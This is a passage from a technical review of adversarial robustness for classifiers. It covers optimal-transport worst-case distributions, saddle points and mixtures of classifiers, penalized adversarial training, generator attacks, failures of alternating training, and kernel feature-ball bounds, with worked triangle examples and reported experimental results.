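These results support part of the proposal to train on transport solutions. Yang and colleagues were surprised that editing a training set once, in advance and without reference to any particular model, made several kinds of classifier more robust, as one would hope from a worst-case distribution. But the improvement came from separating the classes. Adding attacked points often hurt, probably because an attacked point sits close to the other class and a local classifier bends its boundary around it. The transport recipe goes further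 and puts different labels at the same location, which a classifier that copies one neighbour's label cannot represent.

Pruning also has theoretical support. Yang and colleagues define an $r$-optimal classifier as one with the highest possible probability of classifying an input correctly and keeping the same answer within distance $r$, and argue that pruning approximates it. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers trained on pruned data converge to the $r$-optimal classifier as the sample grows.

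### The missing experiment on networks

We can learn little from this about neural networks, which Yang and colleagues did not test. García Trillos and colleagues compute bounds in their experiments but do not train a network on the attacks. In *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021) do train networks, with a method called Sinkhorn Adversarial Training, but they use transport to align a network's internal representations of clean and attacked images, apparently not to generate the attacks. A brief search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that train networks on transport-derived attacks.

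Such an experiment would take fairly little compute. One could take the 1,000-image samples whose worst-case distributions can already be computed and train the same network separately on the clean images, on PGD examples, on the transport examples, and on a mixture of PGD and transport examples. Attacking all four networks with the same strong attack would show whether the transport examples add any robustness beyond what PGD examples give. The perturbation budget would have to be large enough for a good share of the images to have partners, since otherwise the transport examples would be nearly the same as the clean images.

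## Finding worst cases against one family of networks

The worst-case distribution for all classifiers may miss the weak spots of a particular family, as the example with limited slopes showed. One can instead look for the permitted distribution with the highest fixed-attack risk for the family itself:

$$D_\varepsilon(\mathcal G)=\sup_{\tilde\mu:\,W_\infty(\mu,\tilde\mu)\le\varepsilon}\ \inf_{g\in\mathcal G}R(g,\tilde\mu).$$

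A distribution that attains this supremum is a worst-case distribution for $\mathcal G$. The transport solution is one of the candidates, and no fixed attack can force more than the restricted optimum, so

$$R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal F)\ \le\ D_\varepsilon(\mathcal G)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal G).$$

The worst case depends on the family. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) approximated it in *Adversarial Example Games* for linear classifiers, polynomials of degree 3 and polynomials of degree 5, using a toy data set of two interlocking crescents, one per class. The attack on linear classifiers moved all the points of a class by the same vector, while the attacks on polynomials pushed the tips of the crescents towards each other. The fixed-attack risk was lower for the larger families.

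If $D_\varepsilon(\mathcal G)$ is below the restricted optimum, even the best fixed attack understates the adversarial risk of the family's best member.

### Hard classifiers on the triangle

This happens in the triangle with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and a budget of 0.55, where the unrestricted optimum is 0.5. Let $\mathcal G$ contain all hard classifiers. As with equal weights, a hard classifier can fully protect at most one corner. The best corner to protect is corner 1, which can be done by always outputting "1", so the restricted optimum is 0.6.

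Now suppose the adversary must fix the perturbed data before the learner chooses a classifier. The soft classifier that splits its probability evenly in the overlaps has a 0-1 loss of at most 0.5 on any permitted data. Once the data are fixed, a hard classifier that predicts the label with the most weight at each location does at least as well. So $D_\varepsilon(\mathcal G)$ is 0.5, and the adversary gains 0.1 by seeing the classifier first. Because of this gap, no pair of a hard classifier and an attack can be a saddle point.

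A restricted family can have this problem with two labels as well. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, put half of the data at 0 with label $-1$ and a quarter each at $-1$ and $1$ with label $+1$. The adversary can move points by up to 1. The learner has two classifiers, which compute the scores $f_1(x)=-x-1/2$ and $f_2(x)=x-1/2$ and predict the sign of the score. Each is wrong on a quarter of the clean data and on all of it under attack, so the restricted optimum is 1. If the adversary moves first, its best attack sends both outer points to 0 and half of the middle mass to each side, and either classifier then has a risk of 3/4. (A classifier that always gives the same label would have a risk of only 1/2, but this family doesn't contain one.)

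In both examples the family isn't convex. The average of two hard classifiers is a soft classifier, which lies outside the family, and averaging two networks of a fixed size can also give a function outside theirs. Bose and colleagues prove that the order of play doesn't matter if the family and the distance are convex, the loss is convex in the prediction, and the adversary may use any measurable perturbation within the budget. This result covers linear classifiers on fixed features. They call networks "almost convex", but this property doesn't guarantee an exact saddle point.

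### Randomising over the family

A learner can make the family convex by choosing a classifier at random for each prediction. Two hard classifiers are enough for the triangle. At each location, the first outputs the lowest-numbered label whose ball contains it, and the second outputs the highest-numbered one. Alone, the first protects only corner 1 and has an adversarial risk of 0.6, while the second protects only corner 3 and has a risk of 0.75.

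If the learner picks each classifier with probability 1/2, the risk is 1/2. The adversary can move corner 2 into ball 1, where the first classifier is wrong, or into ball 3, where the second is wrong, but it can't move corner 2 anywhere that makes both wrong. The first classifier is always right about corner 1, and the second is always right about corner 3. Every point therefore has an expected loss of at most 1/2.

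The adversary must choose the perturbation before the draw. If it can see which classifier was drawn, the average risk is $(0.6+0.75)/2=0.675$, which is worse than always answering "1". A single soft classifier could also output the averaged probabilities, but taking its most likely label gives a hard classifier again, with a risk of at least 0.6.

Meunier and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\nu$ be a probability distribution over the members of $\mathcal G$, and let $R(\nu,\tilde\mu)$ be their average loss on $\tilde\mu$. Then

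$$\inf_\nu\max_{\tilde\mu}R(\nu,\tilde\mu)=\max_{\tilde\mu}\inf_\nu R(\nu,\tilde\mu)=\max_{\tilde\mu}\inf_{g\in\mathcal G}R(g,\tilde\mu)=D_\varepsilon(\mathcal G).$$

The middle equality holds because, once the data are fixed, a mixture's loss is an average of its members' losses, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The best fixed attack on a family therefore measures what the best mixture can achieve.

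The theorem assumes that the input and parameter spaces are complete and separable, and that closed balls of inputs are compact. The loss must be nonnegative, bounded and measurable. For each classifier, it must also be upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning that its value at a point is never below the limit of its values nearby. Under these conditions, the adversary has an optimal attack and the learner can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. The learner has an optimal mixture if the set of parameters is also compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters.

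The 0-1 loss qualifies for two-class networks with continuous activations if a score of exactly zero counts as an error. Cross-entropy qualifies only if it is bounded, for example by limiting the network's scores. Because cross-entropy is convex, averaging the members' probabilities does at least as well on this loss as drawing a member at random. But Meunier and colleagues cite proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for the 0-1 loss under attack, so a saddle point for cross-entropy does not guarantee a low error rate.

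### Penalising the adversary for distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, train a single network and make the adversary's problem easier to solve. They replace the hard budget with a price $\gamma$ on movement. For a network $g_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, they minimize the average over the data of

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)=\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(g_\theta(x'),y)-\gamma\,\|x'-x\|^2\big\}.$$

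At each training step, the algorithm takes an example, runs gradient ascent on the expression in braces starting from the original input, and updates $\theta$ with an ordinary gradient step at the resulting point. This is close to PGD training, except that the penalty, rather than a projection, keeps the perturbation small.

The inner problem is concave when $\gamma$ is large enough. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most $L$, and if $\gamma\ge L$ the penalty curves downwards at least as fast. (With the squared Euclidean distance, $\gamma\ge L/2$ is enough.) Above that threshold, the problem has a single maximum, and gradient ascent converges to it quickly. Networks with ReLU activations have kinks, so they have no such $L$, and finding their worst perturbation is NP-hard. Sinha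 and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations.

However, a large $\gamma$ permits only small attacks. At an interior maximum, the gradient of the loss equals $2\gamma(x'-x)$, so the input moves by the length of the gradient divided by $2\gamma$. With a gradient of length 1 and $\gamma=2$, it moves by 0.25. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018) object in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* that the method can therefore achieve only a small amount of robustness. Sinha and colleagues accept this and say that with a small $\gamma$ their method becomes a heuristic like the others.

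For smooth losses and a large enough $\gamma$, training provably approaches a stationary point. The average squared gradient falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, down to a floor that depends on how accurately the algorithm solves the inner problem. A stationary point of a network's loss need not be its global minimum, so this result doesn't guarantee that training finds the restricted optimum.

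The method does give an upper bound on a trained model's risk, which PGD can't. For any $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, the loss is at most $\phi_\gamma$ plus the price of getting there, which is at most $\gamma\varepsilon^2$. On a data set of $n$ points, therefore,

$$R_\varepsilon(g_\theta)\ \le\ \gamma\varepsilon^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

The right-hand side is also an upper bound on the restricted optimum. This bound requires the true maximum in $\phi_\gamma$, which is why concavity matters. Sinha and colleagues extend the bound to unseen data by adding a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but they warn that this version may be too loose for security-critical uses.

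On MNIST they set $\gamma$ to about 0.37, which made the inner problem strongly concave for 98% of the training images. With 15 ascent steps per example, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods. Every network they compared had a clean accuracy of at least 99%. Theirs had the lowest error under PGD attacks at small budgets, in both Euclidean and maximum-coordinate distance, but did worse than the others at large budgets.

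### Training a generator against the whole family

Bose and colleagues look for $D_\varepsilon(\mathcal G)$ directly. A generator network $a$ takes an image, its label and some random noise $\xi$, and outputs a perturbed image within the budget. It plays against a classifier from the family:

$$\max_a\ \min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(g(a(x,y,\xi)),y)\big].$$

The inner minimum is the fixed-attack risk of the generator's output. The noise lets the generator map the same image to several points, as the adversary must in the triangle. Training updates the generator with gradient steps that raise the loss and the classifier with steps that lower it.

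For two classes labelled $\pm1$ and linear classifiers $w^\top x$, they solve the game by hand under maximum-coordinate distance. The learner minimizes

$$\mathbb E\big[\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)\big],$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If no weight is zero at the optimum $w^*$, the attack moves each input by $-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*)$, which brings the two class means closer together. It needs no noise. For networks, they leave convergence as an open question.

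They tested how well one attack works on many networks by training a generator against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon$ about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and then attacking other ResNet-18s trained on different images. The generator's attacks succeeded 87.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the best existing method. But a generator trained on non-robust networks raised the error of an adversarially trained network released by Mądry and colleagues only from 12.9% to 21.6%.

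That last number matters to anyone who wants to train on generated images, because the fixed-attack risk depends on the best member of the family. If the family includes the robust network, the 0-1 fixed-attack risk of this attack is at most 21.6% on those images, however badly it fools the other members. In practice, Bose and colleagues also add a term that rewards the classifier for accuracy on clean images. This helps against ordinary targets, but it steers the generator away from the family's most robust members, so it probably doesn't help find the family's worst case. They leave robust training to future work.

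### Learning a mixture

Meunier and colleagues start with a finite list of $L$ classifiers and look for the best probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_L$ to give them:

$$\min_p\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{d(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{k=1}^L p_k\,\ell(g_k(x'),y_i).$$

This is convex in the probabilities $p$, even if the classifiers are complicated networks. In each round, the algorithm attacks the current mixture, measures every classifier's loss on the resulting data, subtracts a small multiple of these losses from $p$, and projects the result onto valid probabilities.

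In the triangle, let $p$ be the probability of the first of the two hard classifiers. The adversarial risk is

$$0.40(1-p)+0.35\max(p,1-p)+0.25p.$$

If $p$ is above 1/2, the adversary moves corner 2 into ball 1. The classifiers' losses are then 0.60 and 0.40, so the update lowers $p$. If $p$ is below 1/2, the adversary moves corner 2 into ball 3. The losses are then 0.25 and 0.75, so the update raises $p$. The risk is lowest at $p=1/2$, where it equals 0.5.

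If the loss is at most $M$ and the attack computes every classifier's loss to within $\delta$, the best of $T$ rounds is within $2\delta+2M\sqrt{L/T}$ of the optimum. For two classifiers ($L=2$) and $M=1$, reducing the second term to 0.05 takes 3,200 rounds. The attack is the difficult step because finding the worst point for a mixture is usually NP-hard.

They also propose a smoothed version that needs no such attack. It samples random points in each ball and replaces the largest loss with

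$$\alpha\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m e^{\,\text{loss}_j/\alpha}\Big),$$

which approaches the largest sampled loss as $\alpha$ falls. The bound on the sampling error contains a factor of $e^{M/\alpha}$, or about 22,000 for $M=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$. In a test with 10 linear classifiers on 1,000 points in the plane, where random sampling is a reasonable attack, the best mixture had a strictly lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier for budgets above 2.

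The version for networks trains the mixture's members and their probabilities together. Most updates use PGD to attack the whole mixture on a batch, then train one randomly chosen member on the attacked batch. Occasional updates adjust the probabilities. This version has no guarantee, and with one member it is ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, mixtures of ResNet-18s improved robust accuracy by a little over 1 percentage point without losing clean accuracy. Compared with standard adversarial training, training took about 4 times as long with two members, 8 times with three and 12 times with four.

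The gain is small for the training time required, and it comes from the better of only two runs per setup. A fair test would also give a single larger network the same training time. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui et al., 2020) reports a much larger gain, with accuracy of 0.55 under an adaptive PGD attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training.

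But attacks on mixtures can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. In the two-classifier example, the average of $f_1$ and $f_2$ is $-1/2$ everywhere, so an attack that follows its gradient would never move the middle point, even though moving it to either side makes one of the classifiers wrong. High accuracy under a gradient attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a mixture than for a single network.

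None of these methods has displaced ordinary adversarial training as the dominant defence.

### Moving and reweighting particles

A wide network is already a kind of mixture, because its output is a weighted sum over neurons. *On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2023) uses this to find an approximate saddle point for networks with one hidden layer. The learner chooses a distribution over neurons, and the adversary chooses a distribution over perturbed inputs, again with a penalty for distance from the original inputs.

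The algorithm gives each data point $x_i$ several perturbed copies $\tilde x_{ij}$ with weights $\omega_{ij}$. If labels stay fixed, the adversary's payoff from a copy is $u_i(\tilde x)=\ell(h(\tilde x),y_i)-c_a\|\tilde x-x_i\|^2$, where $h$ is the current network and $c_a$ is the price of movement. Each step makes two changes:

$$\tilde x_{ij}\leftarrow\tilde x_{ij}+\eta\,\nabla u_i(\tilde x_{ij}),\qquad \omega_{ij}\leftarrow\omega_{ij}\,e^{\eta\kappa\,u_i(\tilde x_{ij})}.$$

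The constants $\eta$ and $\kappa$ control the speed. The algorithm then rescales the weights so that each data point keeps its original mass. The learner's neurons go through the same two changes with the signs reversed, so they move to reduce the risk and gain weight when they help reduce it. Gradient steps can get stuck at a local maximum, but reweighting can shift mass to a better copy on the other side of the ball. At the end, the algorithm averages over time.

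The two-classifier example shows why averaging helps. If the learner uses $f_1$, the adversary moves the middle mass to $-1$. The learner then switches to $f_2$, the adversary moves the mass to $1$, and the learner switches back. This cycle never settles, but on average the learner uses each classifier half the time, which is the optimal mixture and has a risk of 3/4.

García Trillos and García Trillos prove that, with enough particles, the method follows a limiting differential equation over any fixed period. They also prove that the equation's time averages come within any chosen $\delta$ of a saddle point, so the learner's averaged network is within $\delta$ of the lowest penalized risk. The theorem requires a loss that is convex in the prediction, bounded domains and smooth activations such as the sigmoid. Copies and neurons must also start spread over their whole domains, and gradient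 steps must move them only a small distance in total. The proof therefore relies mostly on reweighting particles that are already in the right places. Initial particles can plausibly cover those places in two dimensions, but not in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 images.

A second theorem drops the requirement on the copies if $c_a$ is large enough, much as in the work of Sinha and colleagues. The copies can then start at the original data, as long as the learner moves slowly compared with the adversary, but the neurons must still start spread out. The algorithm also departs from the theorem by averaging each neuron's parameters. The theorem averages whole distributions, which would mean keeping the neurons from every step.

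### When alternating updates fail

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) show that alternating between attack and retraining can fail even for linear classifiers. They study a support vector machine, with a penalty on large weights, that separates two classes labelled $\pm1$. Feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ in one class and $-\mu_i$ in the other, and the features are independent given the label. They call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, because the adversary can then move its class means to zero or past each other.

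Suppose a feature has a mean of $0.01$ in the positive class and $-0.01$ in the negative class, and the attack budget is $0.02$. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attack shifts the positive class's mean from $0.01$ to $-0.01$. Retraining on the attacked data makes the weight negative. The next attack then shifts the positive class's original mean up to $0.03$, and retraining makes the weight positive again. With many such features, the classifier keeps relying on them and never converges.

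The game nevertheless has a saddle point, and the classifier at that point is unique and robust. The adversary shifts the feature by only 0.01, so that its mean is zero in both classes, and the learner ignores the feature. Pinot and colleagues had proved that no equilibrium exists when both players are deterministic, but Balcan and colleagues explain that this proof assumed an adversary that attacks only when doing so changes the prediction.

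This result is encouraging for training on precomputed examples. The weight penalty gives every fixed data set a single best fit, so ordinary training on the saddle point's data would produce the robust classifier. PGD would not find these data, because it attacks the current model at full strength, while the equilibrium attack uses only half the budget on this feature.

In the synthetic experiment by Balcan and colleagues, one robust feature agreed with the label 70% of the time and the other features were non-robust, with the means and budget above. Alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They also trained a classifier directly by putting the formula for the worst attack into the objective, which adds $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ inside the loss, much as in the linear game that Bose and colleagues solved. This classifier had 70% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy.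 On MNIST zeros and ones, with a budget of 64 on the 0 to 255 scale, the direct method reached about 80% robust accuracy after 10 rounds, compared with about 20% for alternating training.

These experiments took five gradient steps on the model between attacks. With one step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy on MNIST. The alternating method's accuracy was about 10 points lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three. Practical adversarial training usually updates the network once per attacked batch, which probably explains why it works better than the theory suggests.

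Networks can still show related problems. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) reports that after many rounds of attack and retraining, a defence that works very well against the latest attack may not work against earlier ones. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes robust overfitting, a fall in test robustness late in training, to non-robust features that the network memorizes after the learning rate drops. It also notes that existing equilibrium results cover only toy models, so nobody knows how much of the linear theory carries over to deep networks.

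Keeping old attacks in the training set, as in the previous section, keeps the learner from forgetting them. Averaging over time addresses cycles when the family is convex or the learner may use a mixture. The distance penalty of Sinha and colleagues also helps because, when it is large enough, the worst perturbation changes only gradually with the parameters. With a hard budget, by contrast, the attack on a linear classifier reverses as soon as a weight changes sign.

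### The cost of mixtures

A mixture of $L$ networks takes $L$ times as much storage as one network. A learner who draws one member at random for each prediction runs only that member, but averaging the members' probabilities requires running all of them. Attacks used in training also have to go through every member.

Random predictions can also be a problem because the same image may get different labels on different runs, and an attacker who can try again gets a new draw each time. The guarantee of 0.5 in the triangle covers only a single attempt. If a perturbed image fools the mixture half the time, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 87.5%.

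*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) offers a partial remedy for classifiers that add random noise to their inputs. It fixes a set of noise draws in advance and builds a deterministic classifier from them. With enough draws, the adversarial losses of the deterministic and random classifiers are closely related with high probability. The two losses can't always be equal, because every hard classifier on the triangle has a risk of at least 0.6.

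People who already have several defences can avoid training new ones. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) sets up a finite game between known attacks and known defences, and uses linear programming to find how often to use each defence. Solving the game takes little compute once the results of each attack against each defence are known, but the guarantee covers only the attacks included in the game.

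## Worst-case examples for kernel methods

Attacks on a network use gradient steps, which can miss the worst perturbation. For a kernel method, the worst case has an exact formula if the adversary perturbs an input's feature vector rather than the input itself. The formula makes robust training much easier, but perturbing the feature vector allows changes that a real attacker could not make.

### Kernels and feature maps

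A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$ is

$$k(x,x')=\exp\Big(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Every kernel has a feature map $\varphi$, which turns an input into a vector (often with infinitely many coordinates) such that $k(x,x')=\langle\varphi(x),\varphi(x')\rangle$. Nobody has to compute these vectors, because kernel values are enough for training and prediction.

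A kernel machine gives each input the score $f(x)=\langle f,\varphi(x)\rangle$ and, when the two labels are $+1$ and $-1$, predicts the sign of the score. Functions of this form make up the kernel space. The norm $\|f\|$ limits how fast a score can change, since $|f(x)-f(x')|\le\|f\|\,\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|$. If $f$ is a weighted sum of similarities, $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i k(x,x_i)$, its squared norm is $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$.

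One example has a point with label $+1$ at 1 and a point with label $-1$ at $-1$, each with weight one half, and uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1. The function $f_0(x)=k(x,1)-k(x,-1)$ has a score of 0.865 at the first point and $-0.865$ at the second, and its norm is 1.315.

### The worst example in closed form

The margin $y f(x)$ is positive when the classifier is right. Suppose the adversary may replace $\varphi(x)$ by $\varphi(x)+d$ for any vector $d$ of length at most $\rho$. The margin then changes by $y\langle f,d\rangle$, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at least $-\rho\|f\|$. The vector $d=-y\rho f/\|f\|$ attains this value, so

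$$\min_{\|d\|\le\rho}\ y\,\langle f,\varphi(x)+d\rangle=y f(x)-\rho\|f\|.$$

The worst example is $\varphi(x)-y\rho f/\|f\|$, which lowers the margin by exactly $\rho\|f\|$. All points of a class move by the same vector, straight towards the decision boundary. With more than two labels, the same argument shows that the true label's lead over each other label $j$, $f_y(x)-f_j(x)$, can fall by $\rho\|f_y-f_j\|$.

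### The training problem

For any loss $L$ that decreases as the margin grows, training against this adversary means solving

$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(y_i f(x_i)-\rho\|f\|\big).$$

The whole problem is convex if $L$ is convex. Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, use the hinge loss $L(m)=\max(0,1-m)$, the usual loss for support vector machines (SVMs). To avoid computing the full kernel matrix, they sample one data point and one random approximation of the kernel at each step. They prove that this method converges to the optimum at a rate of $1/t$ after $t$ steps.

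An ordinary SVM instead minimizes the average hinge loss plus $\lambda\|f\|^2$, so its penalty on the norm does not depend on the data. In the adversarial problem, the norm is inside the loss, so a point whose margin exceeds $1+\rho\|f\|$ adds nothing to the loss. If a share $s$ of the points have a positive loss, the penalty for each extra unit of norm is $s\rho$.

*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2009) showed that the ordinary penalty can also represent an adversary. Suppose the adversary has one total budget $C$ to divide among all the points. It can use all of it on a single point with positive hinge loss, which raises the total loss by $C\|f\|$. The two problems therefore differ in whether the points share a budget or each have their own.

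For the hinge loss, every classifier that adversarial training can produce is one that an ordinary SVM would produce for some penalty. Let $t$ be the norm of the solution to the adversarial problem. That solution also minimizes $\sum_i\max(0,1+\rho t-y_if(x_i))$ among all functions of norm at most $t$. Dividing by $1+\rho t$ turns this into an ordinary SVM with a limit of $t/(1+\rho t)$ on the norm, without changing any predicted label. The adversarial version adds a way to choose the penalty and a guarantee. The rescaling argument fails for the logistic and squared losses, where the solutions can differ.

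### From input shifts to feature shifts

Kernel values also give the distance between two feature vectors:

$$\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|^2=k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x').$$

For a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and an input shift of 0.5, this is $2-2e^{-0.125}\approx0.235$, so the feature vector moves by about 0.485. Smaller shifts move it less. A feature ball of radius 0.485 therefore contains everything the adversary can do with a budget of $\varepsilon=0.5$. In general, the radius for a Gaussian kernel is

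$$\rho=\sqrt{2-2e^{-\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)}}.$$

With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $\sigma$, an input shift of size $\varepsilon$ moves the feature vector by about $\varepsilon/\sigma$ when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\sigma$, and never by more than $\sqrt2$. Rougher kernels need a larger ball in feature space to contain the same input perturbations. With the exponential kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|}$, a shift of 0.01 moves the feature vector by 0.14, compared with 0.01 for the Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$.

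A perturbation budget given in maximum-coordinate distance must first be converted to Euclidean distance. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit can change by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the image can move by up to $28\times8/255\approx0.88$ in Euclidean distance, with pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1. The ball in feature space must be large enough to contain the features of every image within that distance.

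### An upper bound beside the lower one

Every permitted input $x'$ gives a feature vector inside the ball, so for any fixed $f$ the worst loss over the ball is at least the worst loss over inputs. To compare this with the unrestricted optimum, turn the score into a soft classifier that gives label $+1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$. Its cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$. If $\mathcal G$ is a family of such classifiers, then for every $f$ in it

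$$R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal F)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal G)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(f)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-y_if(x_i)+\rho\|f\|}\big).$$

The transport problem gives the left end and the feature ball gives the right end, and neither requires an attack on the model. For the 0-1 loss of the hard classifier, the right end is the share of points with $y_if(x_i)\le\rho\|f\|$.

In the two-point example with $\varepsilon=0.5$, let $\mathcal G$ contain the functions of norm at most 1. As in the earlier threshold example, the unrestricted optimum is 0. The restricted optimum is 0.496, reached when the adversary moves the points to 0.5 and $-0.5$ and the learner uses the best reply, $k(x,0.5)-k(x,-0.5)$ scaled to norm 1. If the learner instead uses $f_0$ scaled to norm 1, the adversarial risk is 0.503 and the feature-ball bound is about 0.61. The lower bound of 0 is far below these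 values only because the norm is limited. Without that limit, multiplying $f_0$ by a large enough constant would bring its adversarial risk arbitrarily close to 0.

Wu and colleagues call their training problem equivalent to adversarial training, which is true only if the adversary perturbs the feature vector $\varphi(x)$. If the adversary perturbs the input $x$ instead, their objective is an upper bound on the adversarial training objective. With a linear kernel, $\varphi(x)=x$ and the two adversaries are the same. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) gives a similar one-sided bound for an adversary with a Wasserstein budget, under a condition on the kernel.

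### Moving the class means together

Cranko, Menon and colleagues (2018), in *Monge blunts Bayes*, prove a lower bound that depends on the family, for an adversary that perturbs real inputs. The argument is short for cross-entropy and two equally frequent classes. Because the logistic loss is convex, $\log(1+e^{-m})\ge\log2-m/2$ for every margin $m$. Let $\tilde m_+$ and $\tilde m_-$ be the average feature vectors of the two classes after an attack. The average margin of $f$ is then $\frac12\langle f,\tilde m_+-\tilde m_-\rangle$, so every function of norm at most 1 has an average loss of at least

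$$\log2-\tfrac14\|\tilde m_+-\tilde m_-\|.$$

The distance in this formula is called the maximum mean discrepancy. If the adversary can shrink it to zero, no model in the family does better than a coin flip. In the two-point example, moving the points to $\pm0.5$ leaves a distance of 0.887 and gives a bound of 0.471, close to the restricted optimum of 0.496.

This adversary only needs to bring the averages closer together, whereas the transport adversary must bring pairs of points to the same location. Cranko and colleagues prove the bound for all proper losses (those for which reporting the true probabilities is optimal). For many of them, including the logistic and squared losses, the best attack within this bound doesn't depend on which loss the learner uses.

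One theorem shows how a weak adversary can become a strong one through repetition. Suppose a map of the inputs multiplies the distance between every pair of feature vectors by at most $1-\eta$. Applying it $J$ times multiplies the transport distance between the classes by at most $(1-\eta)^J$, so with $\eta=0.05$, 14 repetitions cut it by more than half. But each repetition may move the inputs further from where they started, so the theorem does not establish this result for a fixed budget $\varepsilon$.

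Their experiment resembles the first proposal of García Trillos and colleagues because it trains a restricted model on transport-based examples computed in advance. They took 100 handwritten 1s and 100 handwritten 3s, perturbed them to reduce the transport distance between the classes, and fitted a logistic regression. At the smallest budget, training on perturbed digits reduced the log loss on perturbed test digits from 0.11 to 0.02 and slightly improved the loss on clean ones. At the largest budget, it raised the loss on perturbed test digits from 0.74 to 0.96. These losses do not measure adversarial risk, because the test digits were perturbed by the same kind of precomputed attack and not by an attack on the trained model.

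### Kernel regression with adversarial features

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, apply the feature ball to regression, where $y$ is a number and the loss is the squared error. The worst case is again exact, and they minimize

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i-f(x_i)|+\rho\|f\|\big)^2.$$

Their algorithm solves a series of kernel ridge regressions, which are least-squares fits with a penalty $\lambda\|f\|^2$. It starts with equal weights on the data points. After each fit, it computes the errors $r_i=y_i-f(x_i)$ and updates the weights and the penalty:

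$$w_i=1+\frac{\rho\|f\|}{|r_i|},\qquad \lambda=\rho^2+\frac{\rho}{\|f\|}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|r_i|.$$

(As printed, the paper's formula for the quantities used in these updates gives their reciprocals.) Adding a small constant prevents division by zero. Each fit takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, and a few rounds are usually enough.

The penalty rises with the average error, so noisier data get more smoothing without an estimate of the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if the true function has norm $R$, the noise has size $s$ and $\rho$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the average squared error at the data points is at most of order $sR/\sqrt n$, up to smaller terms. Ridge regression achieves the same rate only if $\lambda$ is tuned to the ratio $s/R$. This guarantee is for prediction on clean data, while the guarantee for attacks is the upper bound from the feature ball.

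The evaluation used five regression data sets. The scores below are $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. The last three columns show scores when an attacker could change every input feature by up to 0.1.

| Data set | Feature ball, clean | Ridge, clean | Feature ball, attacked | Ridge, attacked | Input-space training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
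| Pollution | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| US crime | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Wine | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.06 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Abalone | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.13 | −0.16 | −0.11 |

The feature-ball models used the default radius, proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and their scores on clean data did not fall. On abalone, a fixed radius of 0.1 raised the score under attack to 0.30 but lowered the clean score to 0.38. The pollution data cover only 60 places, so the results in that row are very uncertain.

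Feature-space training beats input-space training, which is odd because input-space attacks are the actual threat. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimize. This is plausible, because the input-space models score almost the same as plain ridge regression and so seem to have learned little robustness. Better-tuned input-space training might do much better. The paper gives its training radius as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another.

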